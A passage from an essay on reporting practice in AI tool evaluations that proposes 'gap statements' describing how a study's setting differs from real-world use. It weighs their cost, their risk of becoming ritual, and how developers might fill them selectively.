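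*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its 33 guidelines improves research, and the gap statement illustrated here is also untested. A journal could test gap statements by requiring them from a random half of its authors, then asking buyers to predict how each tool would do in a specific workplace. If the statements work, buyers who read them should make better predictions, whereas the number of completed tables would only measure compliance.

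### Cost, space and ritual

Researchers who build tools often evaluate them too, with little money for either task. Berman and colleagues recognise this and warn that a narrow focus on evaluation could suppress innovation. The full set of guidelines for AI trials would be a heavy burden for a small team. *Principles and Guidelines* rejects a reduced version because its guidelines depend on one another, and suggests templates and training to reduce the burden.

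A gap statement takes much less work than a better study. Authors already know who took part, for how long and on what data, and they can write "none" under evidence if they have none. Naming a setting of use takes some thought, but they presumably had one in mind when they built the tool. Two sentences might be enough for an early prototype, but a company that presents its results as a reason to buy should do more.

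A short paper may not have room for the whole table, but authors can put it in an appendix. The abstract matters more because many people read nothing else. The first sentence of the rewritten claim is longer than the original, at 28 words compared with nine, but it would still fit in most abstracts.

A more serious objection is that the statement would become a ritual. Many papers already end with a caveat that the sample was small and the results may not generalise. The caveat takes no effort to write and applies to almost every study. Other required statements have become just as empty. The appendix to *REFORMS* cites a check of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and in 1,669 cases they did not.

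Documentation templates have the same problem. Ma and colleagues worry that researchers will complete SPHERE cards just for show, and cite interviews with practitioners who used datasheets, a template for describing datasets. Many saw the paperwork as a distraction from more important tasks, and some entered as little as they could. If so, the first condition in the theory of change for dataset documentation fails for some users before any reader sees a warning.

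Asking for a direction makes it harder to give an empty answer such as "the results may not generalise". Authors could still write "unknown" in every row. An editor could ask why but shouldn't insist on a direction, since that would encourage authors to guess, and an unsupported direction is worse for readers than an honest "unknown".

Developers also have a reason to be selective. A company could fill the table with accurate entries, all of them differences that made its tool look worse in the study, such as short training and an old model, and conclude that customers will do even better. Reviewers could counter this by asking which difference most likely made the tool look better. Researchers should also disclose who paid for the study, as both CONSORT-AI and the guidelines for AI trials already require.

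### Gaps that nobody foresees

Authors can't report a difference if they don't know it matters. A gap statement from Judah Folkman's team would have left out the details of handling Endostatin that turned out to be decisive. Readers might still have found a completed table more reassuring than an admission that the team didn't know which details mattered.

Plain documentation offers some protection, because readers can go back to it if a detail turns out to matter. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay propose that authors also state that they have no reason to believe the result depends on anything else. This makes an unspoken assumption explicit so that other researchers can test it, though it doesn't make the result more general.

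Authors could also correct a gap statement after publication, as long as they date each change. Fuchs and colleagues could have added that their AI agent lacked access to the facility's data, which was discovered only when staff brought their own problems. Someone writing a gap statement after a test on public datasets probably would not have predicted this. If it were added later under "setting", the next laboratory would know to check first what the agent can access.
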